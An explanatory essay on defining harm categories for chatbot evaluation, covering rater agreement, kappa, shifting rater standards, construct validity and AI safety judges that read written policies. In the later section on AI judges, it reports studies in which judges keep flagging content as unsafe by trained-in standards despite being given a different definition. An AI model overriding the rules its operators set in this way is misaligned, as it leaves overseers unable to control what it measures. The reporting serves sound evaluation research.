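A drafter can ask raters for their own opinion of each reply, or tell them to apply a written rule even if they disagree with it. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues call the first approach *descriptive* annotation and the second *prescriptive* annotation. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

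| Group | Question and instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own judgment | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed rule | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with full guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | The same question, with only a brief definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures how much several raters agree beyond what would be expected by chance. It is 1 if they always agree and about 0 if they agree no more often than chance.

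The third group matters most to someone writing a taxonomy. Its members were given a definition and told to apply it, but they agreed with each other no more than people who were giving their own opinions, and they disagreed about much the same posts. They had apparently relied on their own views instead. Someone who sends raters a one-sentence definition of bias is probably collecting opinions too, even if the raters appear to be applying the definition.

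Which method is better depends on what the labels are for. A company that trains a filter to enforce its content policy needs labels that follow the policy. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) makes a similar argument about research data. It argues that most existing datasets serve to train yes-or-no classifiers, which need consistent labels, so their creators should ideally have used a rule. But a drafter who has decided to follow ordinary usage first needs to know what ordinary speakers think, and giving raters a rule would hide that.

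Drafters can use the two methods in turn. One group of raters first judges a sample without having seen a definition. A second group then applies the draft rule to the same sample. If most of the first group call the guess about the nurse biased and most of the second group do not, the drafter has found a likely counterexample to the rule.

When raters applying a rule disagree, somebody misread the guidelines or the guidelines don't settle the case, and the drafter can correct either problem. Disagreement among raters giving their own opinions may be what the drafter wanted to find out, or it may be carelessness, and Röttger and colleagues point out that there is no correct label to check against. Opinions are also expensive to collect properly. Röttger and colleagues cite one study that gathered ratings from 641 people but could afford to cover only 15 texts.

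### Asking for facts or for a verdict

A detailed rule usually breaks a judgment into smaller questions and calculates the verdict from the answers, as the draft points rule for hate speech does. This method assumes that people who see the features in a reply would also say it breaks the rule.

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested this assumption with four invented codes: a dress code, a policy on school meals, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. They collected 2,000 photographs or comments for each code, and 20 people judged every item under each of two conditions.

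In the factual condition, participants did not see the code. They said whether each of the three features was present, and the researchers counted a violation if a participant ticked any of them. In the other condition, participants read the code, said whether the item violated it and then picked the features that justified their answer. Logically, the two procedures should give the same result.

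Answers from people who ticked features resulted in more violations under all four codes than answers from people who judged violations directly. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Participants who judged violations were also less likely to say a feature was present, for 11 of the 12 features.

In a further condition, participants learned the context before ticking features, for example that the clothes were for an office or school. Their answers still differed from direct verdicts, so missing context did not explain the difference. The order in which participants gave their verdict and listed the features did not matter either. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation because a wrong verdict is more likely to hurt somebody than a wrong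 description.

Classifiers trained on the ticked features showed the same gap, flagging more violations than people did in their direct verdicts. Training on these features reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels.

This means the drafter of a harm category can't assume that a list of factual criteria will reproduce the norm behind it, even if the norm depends on nothing else. A rater who ticks "negative stereotype" and "addresses a member of the group" has not said that the reply is hateful. The number of features the rule requires also matters. Suppose each of three independent features looks present to 10% of people describing an item and to 5% of people judging it. If any one feature is enough for a violation, the answers of 27% of the describers and 14% of the judges would produce one. Requiring only one feature, as all four codes did, therefore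 turns small differences over features into a larger difference over verdicts.

Of the four settings, the comments are the most similar to chatbot replies, and the effect on them was modest. Only 3.5% of individual comments got significantly different labels in the two conditions, compared with 37.8% of meals. Raters may also give less benefit of the doubt when their verdict can't hurt a person, as with a chatbot's reply, though the study did not test this.

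Direct verdicts may not always be correct. Balagopalan and colleagues leave that question open, and a lenient verdict on a borderline reply does not help the user who received the reply. The drafter can collect direct verdicts on part of the sample, then either set the threshold so that the calculated labels match them or publish the difference. MLCommons separates its scoring rubric from its violation rule, so the drafter can adjust the threshold without writing a new rubric.

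### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement is a poor guide when a category is rare. Suppose two raters read 1,000 replies and each flags 50 of them, or 5%:

| | Rater B flags | Rater B does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A flags | 25 | 25 |
| Rater A does not flag | 25 | 925 |

They agree on 25 + 925 = 950 replies, which is 95%. But two people who each flagged 5% of the replies at random would also agree on most of them, because they would both pass nearly everything. Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters exceed that chance level:

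κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Here *p*ₑ = 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, so

κ = (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.045 / 0.095 ≈ 0.47.

The raters achieved a little under half of the possible agreement beyond chance. This is a fairer description than the 95% figure because, as the table shows, both raters flagged only 25 of the 75 replies that at least one of them flagged.

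When two raters agree on 95% of replies, their kappa still depends on how often they flag a reply. If each rater flags half of the replies, kappa is 0.90. If each flags 2.5%, kappa is slightly below zero, because the raters can reach 95% agreement only by never flagging the same reply. Readers can't tell which case applies when a benchmark reports only "95% agreement" for twelve hazards, some common and some rare.

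Kappa, by contrast, can be low for a rare hazard even when raters make few mistakes, so a fixed pass mark such as 0.8 is much harder to reach for threats than for advice without a disclaimer. Publishing the share of flags that the other rater matched (50% in the example) helps, as does running the pilot on a sample with extra suspicious replies. But kappa depends on how common the category is, so the value from such a sample won't hold for everyday traffic.

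One can also use the formula to check whether raters agreed only because a rule left them almost nothing to flag. If the percentages are averages over pairs of raters, the two figures for each of Röttger's groups imply that the rarer label made up about 20% of all labels in the own-judgment group and about 17% in the group with the detailed rule. The detailed rule therefore got raters to divide the posts in the same places without pushing nearly every post to one side.

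### Narrow rules and real disputes

Raters can agree almost perfectly on a definition of hate speech that misses much of it. They would agree on whether "the reply contains a word from this list of fifty slurs", but that definition would miss every insult that uses other words. AILuminate's disclaimer test has the same advantage and defect. If a revision raises agreement, the drafter should check which cases the definition no longer covers. If the first group of raters had called most of those cases hateful, the revision has made the rule easier to apply by making it cover less hate speech.

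Low agreement is harder to interpret because the wording may be unclear, the raters may be careless, or they may understand one another and still disagree. If clearer guidelines and worked examples raise agreement, the wording was probably part of the problem. Asking people to rate some replies twice within a short period exposes carelessness. Over a longer period, as *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) notes, the same person may label the same comment differently because their beliefs have changed.

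Real disputes are often between groups of people. Röttger and colleagues cite a study of eight countries in which people differed strongly over how harmful sexually explicit language is, while people in all eight saw support for mass murder as very harmful. Rewording "harmful" will not settle the disagreement over explicit language. A rule can override it, but then somebody has to choose which country's view the rule adopts.

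Majority votes hide disagreements between groups of raters. Suppose 100 people rate a joke about a religious minority, and 20 of them belong to it. If 18 of those 20 find the joke demeaning and only 8 of the other 80 do, 26% object overall, and a majority vote labels the joke harmless. The overall figure would be the same if about 26% of each group had objected, but the drafter would have much less reason to worry that the label ignored the minority's view.

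Lora Aroyo and colleagues at Google built the DICES dataset (2023), which records every individual safety rating of a set of chatbot conversations, together with the rater's age group, gender and ethnicity. In one of its two parts, more than 100 Americans rated each of 350 conversations. The other has 990 conversations and raters from the United States and India. With that many ratings per conversation, a developer can compare the groups' ratings before deciding how to combine them, or report each group's ratings separately.

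Raters' group labels can be wrong. According to *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements*, crowdsourcing platforms can't prevent raters from misstating who they are, and some workers use private networks to appear to be in another country. Members of a group also disagree among themselves. The split over the joke is a reason to ask the 18 raters what they objected to, because they may name a feature that the definition lacks.

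Paying or ranking raters by how well they agree with others can remove the evidence of a dispute without settling it. In October 2022, Community Notes, the system through which users of the social network X attach corrections to posts, introduced a score that rises when a person's ratings match a note's eventual status. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) compared ratings before and after the change and found that, among people who were already active, their own alignment with a note predicted their rating of it less well. The share of uncontroversial notes that ended up as "Helpful" rose from 6.2% to 19.9%, but the share of controversial notes rose only from 6.1% to 12.6%.

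These comparisons don't show whether the raters became fairer or learned to predict the winning side and vote with it. A company that pays bonuses for matching the majority faces the same uncertainty, because its kappa would rise either way.

### Raters whose standards move

Agreement at one moment doesn't guarantee that the category will stay the same. The raters may all shift together, which would leave kappa unchanged.

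In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, they made blue dots rarer for some students, who then began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students who kept seeing the original mixture did not change how they judged the colours.

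The effect persisted even when the researchers told participants that blue dots would become rarer, instructed them to be consistent, or offered them money for consistency. It reversed when blue dots became more common. In another study, people decided whether computer-generated faces were threatening. As threatening faces became rarer, participants began to judge neutral ones as threatening.

The last of the seven studies most resembles rating chatbots. Participants acted as members of an ethics board and read 240 proposals for scientific studies. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

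Suppose a chatbot produces 100 hateful replies in every 10,000, and an update cuts that to 50. If the raters respond by flagging 40 milder replies that they would previously have passed, the count falls only to 90. The developer will conclude that the update hardly worked, and a critic that the problem is hard to fix.

People may apply a category more broadly or more narrowly when examples of it become rare. Airport screeners and radiologists, for instance, tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that the direction depends on whether people are told after each answer if they were right. When blue dots fell from 50% to 10% of the total, participants without feedback called more of the ambiguous dots blue, while those with feedback called fewer blue. This is probably because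 feedback draws attention to false alarms, which make up a growing share of the mistakes as real targets become rarer.

Albrecht and Spektor report in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* that the widening occurs in judgments of women's body size but not men's. They also describe a later study by Levari, where the effect shrank or vanished when the rarer category included more extreme examples, so that the ambiguous ones no longer stood out. None of these experiments used chatbot replies, and professional raters applying a detailed rule may be more consistent than students answering a one-word question.

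Practice can change raters even if the mix of cases stays the same. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compared how people described attempts at social influence before and after they gained experience. The wording shifted towards what might happen in 335 descriptions of consequences, and towards what definitely would happen in 74. Such caution could make an experienced rater more reluctant to call advice harmful.

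A drafter can detect these shifts by including the same set of replies, called anchor cases, in every batch without telling the raters. The set should include many borderline replies, since raters will keep flagging the clear ones even if their standard shifts. If raters flagged 30% of the borderline anchors in January and 45% of the same replies in December, their standard has changed.

Showing raters a few examples at the start is not a substitute, because Lyu and colleagues found in control experiments that examples made no difference to the shift. Constant feedback would probably replace one distortion with the other. Mixing clear violations from older models into each batch looks more promising because it maintains the number and range of bad cases, but it means paying people to read more abuse.

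### When the concept itself expands

The wider community's use of a word also changes, but over a much longer time. *Concept Creep* (Haslam, 2016) argues that psychology's concepts of harm, including abuse, bullying, trauma and prejudice, have expanded *horizontally* to new kinds of case and *vertically* to milder ones. "Bias" has arguably expanded in both ways. Calling a speech recogniser biased for its errors on a dialect extends the word horizontally from biased people, and calling a slightly curt reply biased extends it vertically from slurs.

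Levari and colleagues take no position on whether expansion is good or bad. It may be justified if people have come to notice injuries that earlier definitions ignored. But an unannounced expansion makes comparisons between years unreliable. A taxonomy should correct for drift in a rater's standard during a contract, but if it follows ordinary usage, it should eventually change its definition when the public comes to use the word differently.

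Dated versions let the drafter hold the definition fixed between revisions and use the anchors to check that raters still follow it. At a revision, raters label the anchors and one period's replies under both the old and the new wording. If the old wording gives 200 violations for that period and the new wording gives 260, readers can tell that a similar rise across the changeover may come from the new wording alone, without any change in the chatbot. A classifier trained on the old labels will keep applying the old definition until somebody relabels its training data.

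### Does the procedure measure the category?

Raters who are consistent and have a high kappa may still be measuring the wrong thing. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a procedure measures what it is supposed to measure. There is no definitive list of biased replies to compare ratings with, so researchers look for indirect evidence. Wallach and colleagues describe seven kinds, of which four are especially useful here.

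*Content validity* is the extent to which the definition and the procedure cover the important parts of the concept and nothing else. In the example of text that demeans social groups, people with disabilities might point out that the list of patterns omits calling them "inspirational". An audit of the procedure might find other faults, such as a bug that leaves one pattern out of the total.

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two well-known tests of stereotyping, do poorly on this check. They contain sentences that differ in the group or trait they mention. One CrowS-Pairs item says that nobody would expect an important discovery from a female astrophysicist, and its partner says the same of a male one. If a language model gives the stereotypical sentence the higher probability, the test counts this as bias. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett et al., 2021) examined four tests of this kind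 and found that they often failed to make clear what they were measuring.

Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, list some of the flaws that paper found: typing errors, missing words, pairs that differ in more than one respect, and comparisons between groups or attributes that are not comparable. If the two sentences in a pair differ in both the group and the verb, nobody can tell which difference the model responded to. Careful editing would fix that, but not the problem that Wallach and colleagues identify, which is that crowdworkers had to decide for themselves what a stereotype is, including whether a true generalisation about a group can be one. Like Röttger's third group, they had a short definition and no guidelines.

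Truong and colleagues propose that evaluators specify three things before measuring unfairness: the benefit or harm at stake, the characteristics that should not affect it, and those that may. For the careers chatbot, these could be the suggested salary, the user's sex, and the user's qualifications and experience. The chatbot is fair if men and women with the same qualifications and experience get the same distribution of suggested salaries. People can still disagree about the lists, for instance about whether a career break may affect the salary, but raters no longer have to interpret the word "unfair".

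*Convergent validity* is the extent to which a measure's results agree with those of other measures of the same or a closely related concept. Van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) report in *Undesirable Biases in NLP* that many measures meant to capture the same bias are not positively correlated. One popular test compares how close words for different groups are to pleasant and unpleasant words in a model's internal representation. It does not seem to predict bias in the tasks that use the representation.

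When bias measures don't correlate, one of them may be bad, but they may also measure different things under one name. Dev, Sheng and colleagues (2021), in *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP*, matched 43 bias measures to five kinds of harm, including stereotyping, erasure and worse quality of service. Several of the measures test how a program links pronouns to people. They classify one that uses occupations as a measure of stereotyping and erasure, and another that uses terms for people's identity as a measure of quality of service. A model could do well on one and badly on the other without the results contradicting each other.

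*Discriminant validity* is the reverse check, that a measure does not track something the concept excludes. A count of demeaning text, for example, should not simply reproduce a count of angry text. In a less obvious example from van der Wal and colleagues, a small language model may get a low bias score because it can't interpret the questions and so gives random answers, which favour no group. The score would then partly measure ability, and improving the model would seem to make it more biased. Evaluators can check for this by comparing the bias scores with scores on similar questions unrelated to groups.

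*Consequential validity* concerns what happens when people use the measure. A filter built on the count of demeaning text might block replies to people with disabilities who want help writing about insults they have received. Testing only three social groups gives developers a reason to neglect the others. Van der Wal and colleagues leave this check out because it doesn't bear on whether a tool measures what it is meant to. They are right that accuracy and consequences are different questions, since using an accurate count can still do damage. But a taxonomy exists to guide decisions, so its authors should report the consequences, preferably apart from the evidence on accuracy.

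These checks are uncommon. For *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Many of the benchmarks measured concepts with vague or disputed definitions, and only about 16% used statistical tests to compare models. A two-point difference between models on such a benchmark may reflect the choice of questions, the definition or chance.

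### Features that need not go together

One standard check suits some definitions and misleads for others. Psychologists often test whether the items of a questionnaire are *internally consistent*, meaning that people who score high on one item tend to score high on the rest. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. For *k* items with equal variances and an average correlation of *r*, it is

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

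Five items with an average correlation of 0.6 give an alpha of 0.88, which most researchers would consider good. With an average correlation of 0.05, alpha is 0.21, and the textbook advice would be to drop the items that don't fit.

Whether to take this advice depends on how the items relate to the concept. In a *reflective* measure, the concept causes the items. Somebody's skill at arithmetic affects their answers to every sum on a test, so people who get one sum right should tend to get the others right, and removing one sum hardly matters. In a *formative* measure, the items make up the concept. A household's cost of living is made up of costs such as rent, food and transport. Rent can rise while food gets cheaper, and a measure that left out rent because it didn't correlate with food would no longer measure the cost of living.

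Wallach and colleagues say that a concept may either cause the things an evaluator observes or be defined by them. A cluster definition is usually of the second kind, called formative. A reply counts as hateful because it has enough of the listed features, which need not share an underlying cause. Slurs and polite claims that a group is inferior may rarely occur in the same reply, but both belong on the list. Similarly, the definition "at least three of A, B, C and D" can be used whether or not A tends to accompany B.

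Low internal consistency is therefore no evidence against such a definition, and trying to raise it can make the definition worse. The easiest way to get a high alpha for a hate category is to keep the overlapping features about slurs and insults and drop the one about claims of inferiority. Van der Wal and colleagues note that a test made of copies of one item would be perfectly consistent, and that nobody should expect very high consistency from items about different kinds of bias.

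Consistency remains a sensible test *within* a feature. If three questions all ask whether a reply insults the user, the answers should agree, and a question that doesn't fit is probably badly worded. For the list as a whole, the drafter needs other evidence. It should show that raters can recognise each feature, that removing any one feature would make some verdicts wrong, and that experts and people exposed to the harm find nothing important missing. Van der Wal and colleagues also suggest checking whether a combined score predicts real harm better than its parts do. The overall scores published for CrowS-Pairs, which covers nine types of bias, and StereoSet, which covers four, need this check.

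The same word can need a reflective measure in one project and a formative one in another. An engineer may suspect that one flaw in how a model internally represents gender causes its stereotyped translations, its guesses about nurses and its salary advice. If so, the three should tend to occur together across models, and a lack of correlation would count against the theory. The author of a harm taxonomy who lists all three under "bias" isn't claiming that they share a cause, and has to include the salary advice whether or not the same models also produce stereotyped translations.

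## Giving the definition to an AI judge

Human raters are too slow and expensive to label every reply in a large test, so developers usually use an AI judge for most of the labelling. The definition then becomes part of the judge's prompt, and the drafter has to test it again, because wording that people apply consistently may have little effect on a language model.

### Turning the definition into instructions

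OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written with ROOST, a maker of open-source moderation tools, divides a judge's instructions into four parts. The right-hand column applies them to the rule "a reply is biased if it guesses a person's job from their sex".

| Part | Contents | For the party guest |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What to judge and how to answer | Return 1 if the reply breaks the rule and 0 if it does not |
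| Definitions | Meanings of key terms | "Guessing" includes naming one guest as the more likely nurse |
| Criteria | What breaks the rule and what does not | Picking the woman because of her sex breaks it; reporting that most nurses are women does not |
| Examples | Four to six labelled cases near the boundary | "The man must be the surgeon": 1. "I can't tell from their clothes": 0 |

OpenAI advises policy writers to avoid words such as "generally" and "usually", to state which rule takes precedence when two conflict, and to send unclear cases to a person. A single-criterion definition usually needs little rewriting to meet this advice, but a cluster definition needs its points and threshold written out. An AI judge can't use "hateful replies usually contain an insult" to classify a reply that contains no insult.

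OpenAI's early tests suggest that a policy works best at 400 to 600 tokens, or a few hundred words, and that each further policy in the same prompt slightly reduces accuracy. A drafter with twelve categories may get more accurate results from twelve short prompts than from one long one, though the judge must then be run twelve times on every reply.

### Fixed categories and policies read at run time

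For many safety filters, developers choose a list of categories, collect labelled examples and train a classifier to reproduce the labels, instead of having a model read a definition in this way. According to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), Meta's Llama Guard has 14 fixed categories and Google's ShieldGemma has six. An operator can exempt a category from Llama Guard, but has to retrain it to restructure the categories. If the raters who labelled the examples misunderstood the definition, the classifier learns to reproduce their mistakes.

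A newer kind of classifier reads a policy each time it labels something, so the drafter can change the definition by editing the text. OpenAI released one, gpt-oss-safeguard, in two sizes in October 2025. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test with several policies in one prompt. The larger version labelled 46.3% of the texts correctly under every policy, compared with 43.6% for the smaller one and 43.2% for OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-5-thinking.

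OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. Training a classifier therefore makes sense for a stable category with plenty of labels, while a model that reads the written policy makes more sense when the drafter is still revising the definition.

Several successors combine the two approaches. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) and *SingGuard* (2026) come with a default taxonomy that operators can narrow, extend or replace at run time. SingGuard's developers also trained it on varied policies and counterfactual labels, which should teach it that the right label for content can depend on the policy. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a model that picks the applicable policy from an editable tree and then classifies the content under it. The model made the right safety decision in 93.7% of 7,033 test cases.

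Reading a policy is harder than recognising a familiar category. *LPG* (2026) points out that the model has to find the relevant clauses in a document that may be long, then base its verdict on them. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 conversations in ten areas adapted from AILuminate. Each conversation came with three policies of increasing difficulty, and the models had to list exactly the rules the conversation violated. The first policy contained independent rules, the second added exceptions and conditions, and the third used invented concepts to express rules of all these kinds.

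| Share of cases with exactly the right list | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | With invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

An exact match is a strict test. The easiest policies had 16 rules on average, so a model that judged each rule correctly 96% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole list right only about half the time. Some mismatches may also be errors in the answer key, which other language models produced by majority vote, though experts who reviewed a sample agreed with the key in over 90% of cases.

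When Zhang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-safeguard one rule at a time, together with the relevant context from the policy, its score on policies with exceptions rose from 2.0% to 42.3% (third row of the table). Someone writing a cluster definition, such as a points rule for hate speech, could likewise ask an AI judge about each feature separately and add up the points with ordinary software.

Models often matched keywords without checking who was speaking or whether the statement was a denial, and this mistake would affect such a rule however the drafter arranged it. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a view that the chatbot had only reported as the chatbot's own, so a history lesson that quotes a slur could still get points for using one.

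### Changing the definition

A judge may give the right labels without using the definition, because it learned something similar in training. Testing for this requires changing the definition and checking whether the labels change too. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 13 judges in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. Ten were general-purpose models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and three were safety classifiers, including Llama Guard 4 and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard.

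Their main test set contained 779 user requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, along with chatbots' replies. Human annotators had recorded whether each text concerned misinformation, self-harm, sex, child sexual exploitation, or violence and hate, and how severe it was. Alloula and colleagues could therefore work out the correct label under a new definition without asking anyone to reread the texts. They gave the judges five versions of the instructions:

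| Definition | What counts as unsafe |
|---|---|
| None | The instructions do not say |
| Base | Severe content in any of the five categories, but not neutral information |
| Altered A | As in the base definition, except that every mention of sex is unsafe and no mention of self-harm is |
| Altered B | Any mention of the five categories, including neutral information |
| Absurd | Any mention of a ball sport |

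Removing the base definition changed average accuracy by no more than 0.02. This alone does not prove that the judges ignored it, since a judge that already applied the same definition would give the same labels without it.

The altered definitions separate these possibilities. Under altered B, for example, a request for self-harm resources becomes unsafe. On the multilingual requests, the judges should have changed over 15% of their verdicts to follow the altered definitions, but they changed only about 5% on average. Their accuracy fell by up to 0.15.

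The results with the ball-sports definition show that the judges' trouble was not a general inability to follow instructions. Most judges correctly labelled more than 95% of a set of texts about sports and other harmless subjects, though Llama Guard and another safety classifier, Nvidia's Nemotron, did noticeably worse. The judges also applied the definition to the multilingual requests, none of which mentioned sport, so the correct label was always "safe". Most judges gave that label, but the Claude models and Cohere's small Tiny Aya got between 15% and 45% wrong because they kept flagging requests that were dangerous in the usual sense.

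Alloula and colleagues then replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with classes 1 and 2 and removed every reference to safety. Under the altered definitions, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts as before, though still fewer than they should have. This suggests that when the judges saw the word "unsafe", they applied a boundary learned in training instead of the one in the written definition.

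However, a changed verdict isn't always correct. Alloula and colleagues report ten comparisons for the altered definitions, and neutral labels raised accuracy in eight and lowered it in two. The best result was for altered A on the multilingual requests, where balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) rose from 57.5% to 68.1%. The worst was for altered B on the same requests together with the chatbots' replies, where it fell from 68.4% to 49.4%, about the same as guessing.

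Besides using different labels, the neutral instructions stated directly which content belonged in which class, while the original ones used an intermediate step, "high" or "low" severity. The more direct layout may explain part of the improvement.

The judges had to answer without explaining themselves, which may have put them at a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 handled complicated policies better when it had more time to reason. Newer models may also follow unusual definitions more closely, but a drafter cannot infer this from their accuracy. Among the 13 judges, those that agreed more with human labels were not consistently better or worse at following an altered definition. A judge can therefore have a high kappa with raters who use a conventional definition and still ignore an unconventional one.

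In a harm taxonomy, then, a judge can apply the meaning of a term it learned in training instead of the one the drafter chose. The risk is greatest where a definition deliberately departs from common usage. AILuminate passes a reply that gives a wrong dosage if it includes a disclaimer, but a judge trained to recognise dangerous advice might still fail it. The published total would then no longer be a count under the AILuminate standard, even if the judge's verdict is arguably better. A second organisation that used the same judge with a different definition might get a similar count, and both organisations would mistake this for agreement between their standards.

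A filter should have some resistance to the definition it is given, because an operator could write a policy declaring that encouragement of suicide is safe. But a judge that measures how often replies meet a definition should apply the definition it is given.

Judges do use new facts when they are given them. In another experiment, Alloula and colleagues used 194 English requests containing slang or references to events from after July 2024. Adding a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the judges' average F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, by 0.06. Explaining a new code word for a group in the definition of a hate category may therefore help the judge, though changing where it draws the boundary of a familiar category is harder.

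### Which parts of a definition matter

Experiments on hate speech show which parts of a definition affect a model's labels. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) breaks 20 definitions from research papers, online platforms, official documents and chatbots into 14 elements. Four form a basic definition: some content, malevolent intentions, a target, and a connection to characteristics the target group shares. Others add detail or further points, such as likely consequences, exceptions, or the fact that hate can be implicit.

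They combined the elements into new definitions and gave them to three fairly small models. The scores below, out of 100, are for HateCheck, a set of test sentences written to expose particular mistakes. Each is the average of the F1 scores for hateful and non-hateful sentences.

| Model | No definition | HateCheck's own definition | Best of the new definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 84.8 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
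| Mistral-7B | 78.6 | 75.1 | 81.7 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 72.2 | 76.0 | 76.3 |

Although the test's own definition describes how the sentences were meant to be labelled, it helped only Flan-T5. Llama-3 did best with no definition, perhaps because it had seen HateCheck in training, as Melis and colleagues suspect. The best new definition for Mistral added a list of characteristics, the likely consequences and a sentence on implicit hate. The same additions lowered Llama-3's score to 76.0. A drafter who has tuned a definition for one judge will therefore have to test it again before switching to another.

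Single elements of the definition had clearer effects. One was an exception for attacks on a person's ideas, opinions or personality, which may be offensive but are not hate speech. Without a definition, Mistral mislabelled 34.8% of the sentences that look hateful but are not, and this fell to 23.3% when the definition included the exception. Such an exception may work because it addresses a mistake the model is making, whereas a general definition mostly repeats what the model has already learned.

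Even so, some mistakes persisted with every wording. Llama-3 mislabelled about 94% of sentences that quote hate speech to condemn it. Zhang and colleagues found the same confusion between quoting and endorsing in much newer models.

*Untangling Hate Speech Definitions* (2024) reports similarly mixed effects for a Llama 3 model given three different definitions. Some of the hate speech the model missed fell under components that its definition lacked. It also detected more personal attacks when the definition did not restrict hate speech to attacks on groups. But missing components explained only some of the errors, and the paper concludes that the model relied more on its prior knowledge than on the definition alone. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that judges overrated the harmfulness of replies that agreed to a harmful request but gave no useful help,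 even when instructed to count such replies as harmless.

### Having a model draft the definition

Collecting 20 definitions and sorting their parts takes a lot of work, and many evaluators skip it. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could do it for them. The result is a *concept specification*, a systematized concept in a structured format.

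A specification consists of *patterns*, which are sentence templates with gaps called *slots*. One pattern for hate-based rhetoric is text that refers to a *target group* and conveys a *hate expression* towards it. Each slot has a list of possible *slot values*. For example, the target group can be defined by religion or disability, and the hate expression can be a slur, a negative stereotype or a comparison with animals. If matching any one pattern is enough, a specification is a kind of cluster definition, in which each pattern is a set of jointly sufficient features.

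Agarwal and colleagues built two *systematizers*, both using OpenAI's o3, to write specifications of two concepts, hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy. The direct one wrote each specification from a single prompt that explained the task, the format and the criteria for a good result. The multi-agent one produced a literature report, simulated a discussion among experts, and then drafted and criticised the specification in several rounds. For comparison, the researchers also translated an earlier published account of each concept into the same format by hand.

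An expert on each concept then spent about 15 hours scoring its three specifications from 1 to 5:

| | Multi-agent | Direct | Translated by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-based rhetoric: clarity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hate-based rhetoric: ease of measurement | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Hate-based rhetoric: fineness of distinctions | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Digital empathy: clarity | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Digital empathy: ease of measurement | 3 | 4 | 2 |
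| Digital empathy: fineness of distinctions | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The hand translations scored poorly partly because the original papers were not written for this format, so the scores are weak evidence that o3 outperforms a careful human drafter. The more elaborate process did not reliably produce a better specification, but it leaves a record of reports and discussions that a critic can check to see why the specification includes a pattern.

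The experts' comments are more useful than the scores. In the multi-agent specification for hate, the definition of "target group" listed characteristics that were missing from the slot values, and the values included migration status, which was missing from the definition. One value was circular, defining race and ethnicity as references to groups by race and ethnicity. The slot for claims of inferiority covered intelligence and morals but not appearance, so a judge would have no value to assign to a reply that called a group ugly. A drafter who notices such faults can fix them in an afternoon.

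Agarwal and colleagues also measured how much two specifications of the same concept have in common. They labelled the same texts under both, then trained a simple statistical model to predict each label in the second specification from all the labels in the first. *Information recoverability* is

1 − *CE*/*H*,

where *H* is the uncertainty about a label before one sees the first specification's labels, and *CE* is the prediction error, which estimates the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A score of 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means that the first set of labels is no help. For a label that applies to half the texts, a score of 0.4 is roughly like predicting it correctly 85% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

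| Hate-based rhetoric: labels used to predict | Multi-agent labels | Direct labels | Hand-translated labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent | – | 0.505 | 0.358 |
| Direct | 0.391 | – | 0.345 |
| Hand-translated | 0.372 | 0.432 | – |

The scores range from 0.345 to 0.505, so each specification makes many distinctions that the others don't. Even the two that o3 drafted from the same short description divide hate-based rhetoric differently. The scores for digital empathy are lower still, from 0.124 to 0.317. Noise in the labels may explain some of the shortfall.

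These figures do not measure how often the specifications would disagree on whether a text is hateful at all, because two specifications could classify the same texts as hateful but sort them into different kinds. But if a developer publishes a breakdown by kind of hate speech, the choice of specification could affect that breakdown as much as any change in the chatbot.

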